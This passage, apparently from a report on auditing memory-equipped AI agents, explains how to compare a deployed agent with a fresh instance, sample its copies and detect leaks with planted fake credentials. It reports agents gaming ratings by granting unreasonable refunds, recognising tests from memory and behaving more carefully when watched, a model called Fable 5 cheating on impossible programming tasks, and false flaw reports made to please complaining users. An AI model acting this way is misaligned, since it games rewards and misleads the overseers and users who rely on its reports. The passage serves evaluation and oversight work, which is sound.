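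The most immediate obstacle is that the operator may have no right to share the support agent's notes, which contain customers' names and the company's secrets. Reading the notes would not be enough anyway. Liang and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded did not reliably predict how often the agent would act unsafely with it. The assessor needs to know how the agent behaves, and the operator can run the assessor's tests on frozen copies of the agent inside its own systems and return the scores without handing over the memory.

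The operator has an interest in good scores, so the assessor should supply the tests at the last moment and ask for logs it can check. Tests can also be scored without anyone reading private text, such as real customers' records. Al-Tawaha and colleagues put unique fake credentials in an agent's files and had a program search for those strings in its replies, the files it wrote and its tool calls.

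Many agents exist in thousands of copies, each with its own memory. Two copies of the same age can differ sharply, because a single event can change one of them. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. By round 60 it had begun to connect refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe behaviour rose sharply.

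If 1% of copies hold a dangerous note, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Risk tends to grow with the length of a copy's history, so the assessor can add extra copies from among the oldest and those with the widest permissions. When many copies share one memory store, the number of stores matters more than the number of agents. Alternatively, the operator can save work by running a few short safety tests on every copy's snapshot each night and sending only the suspicious ones for a full comparison.

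An agent may also recognise a test from its memory. If last quarter's safety tests came from a customer called "Test User", the support agent may have a note about them and behave carefully when it sees the name. The fresh instance has no such note, so the experienced one looks safer than it is. Switching off memory writes during tests prevents this, as well as contamination of the test items. But the agent also learns from ordinary work what normal requests look like, so a test in which an unknown department requests an unusual payment may still seem suspicious only to the experienced instance.

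The best approach is to build the tests from the agent's own recent tickets and change only the detail that makes them dangerous. The assessor can then search the log for any memory entry about tests that the agent read before acting, remove that entry from a copy of the memory, and run the task again. If the agent behaves worse without it, the original score was too favourable.

If the comparison finds no difference, it may have missed one for any of the reasons that produce a false zero on ordinary work. Rare harms are especially easy to miss. If the experienced instance passes all of 100 independent safety tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. An agent that passes one kind of test can also fail another. Fable 5's notes barely changed how often it cheated on programming tasks. But when users had complained to it about overly lenient feedback, its notes led it to report flaws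 in 53.9% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

The assessor can write tests based on the agent's memory. For each standing rule in the agent's notes, someone with access to the notes thinks of a situation where following the rule would do harm, then puts both the deployed agent and a fresh instance in that situation. If a note says to skip confirmation, for example, the test could involve a large payment to a new account. This tests the agent more thoroughly than any fixed list, but it depends on someone noticing which rules are dangerous.

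A difference of zero means only that the stored experience has not changed the agent's behaviour on those tests, and the agent may still be unsafe. Fable 5 cheated on nearly one in five of the impossible programming tasks with its notes, and on nearly as many without them. An assessor who reported only the one-point difference would leave out the larger problem, that the agent was already cheating at nearly the same rate when it was first deployed.
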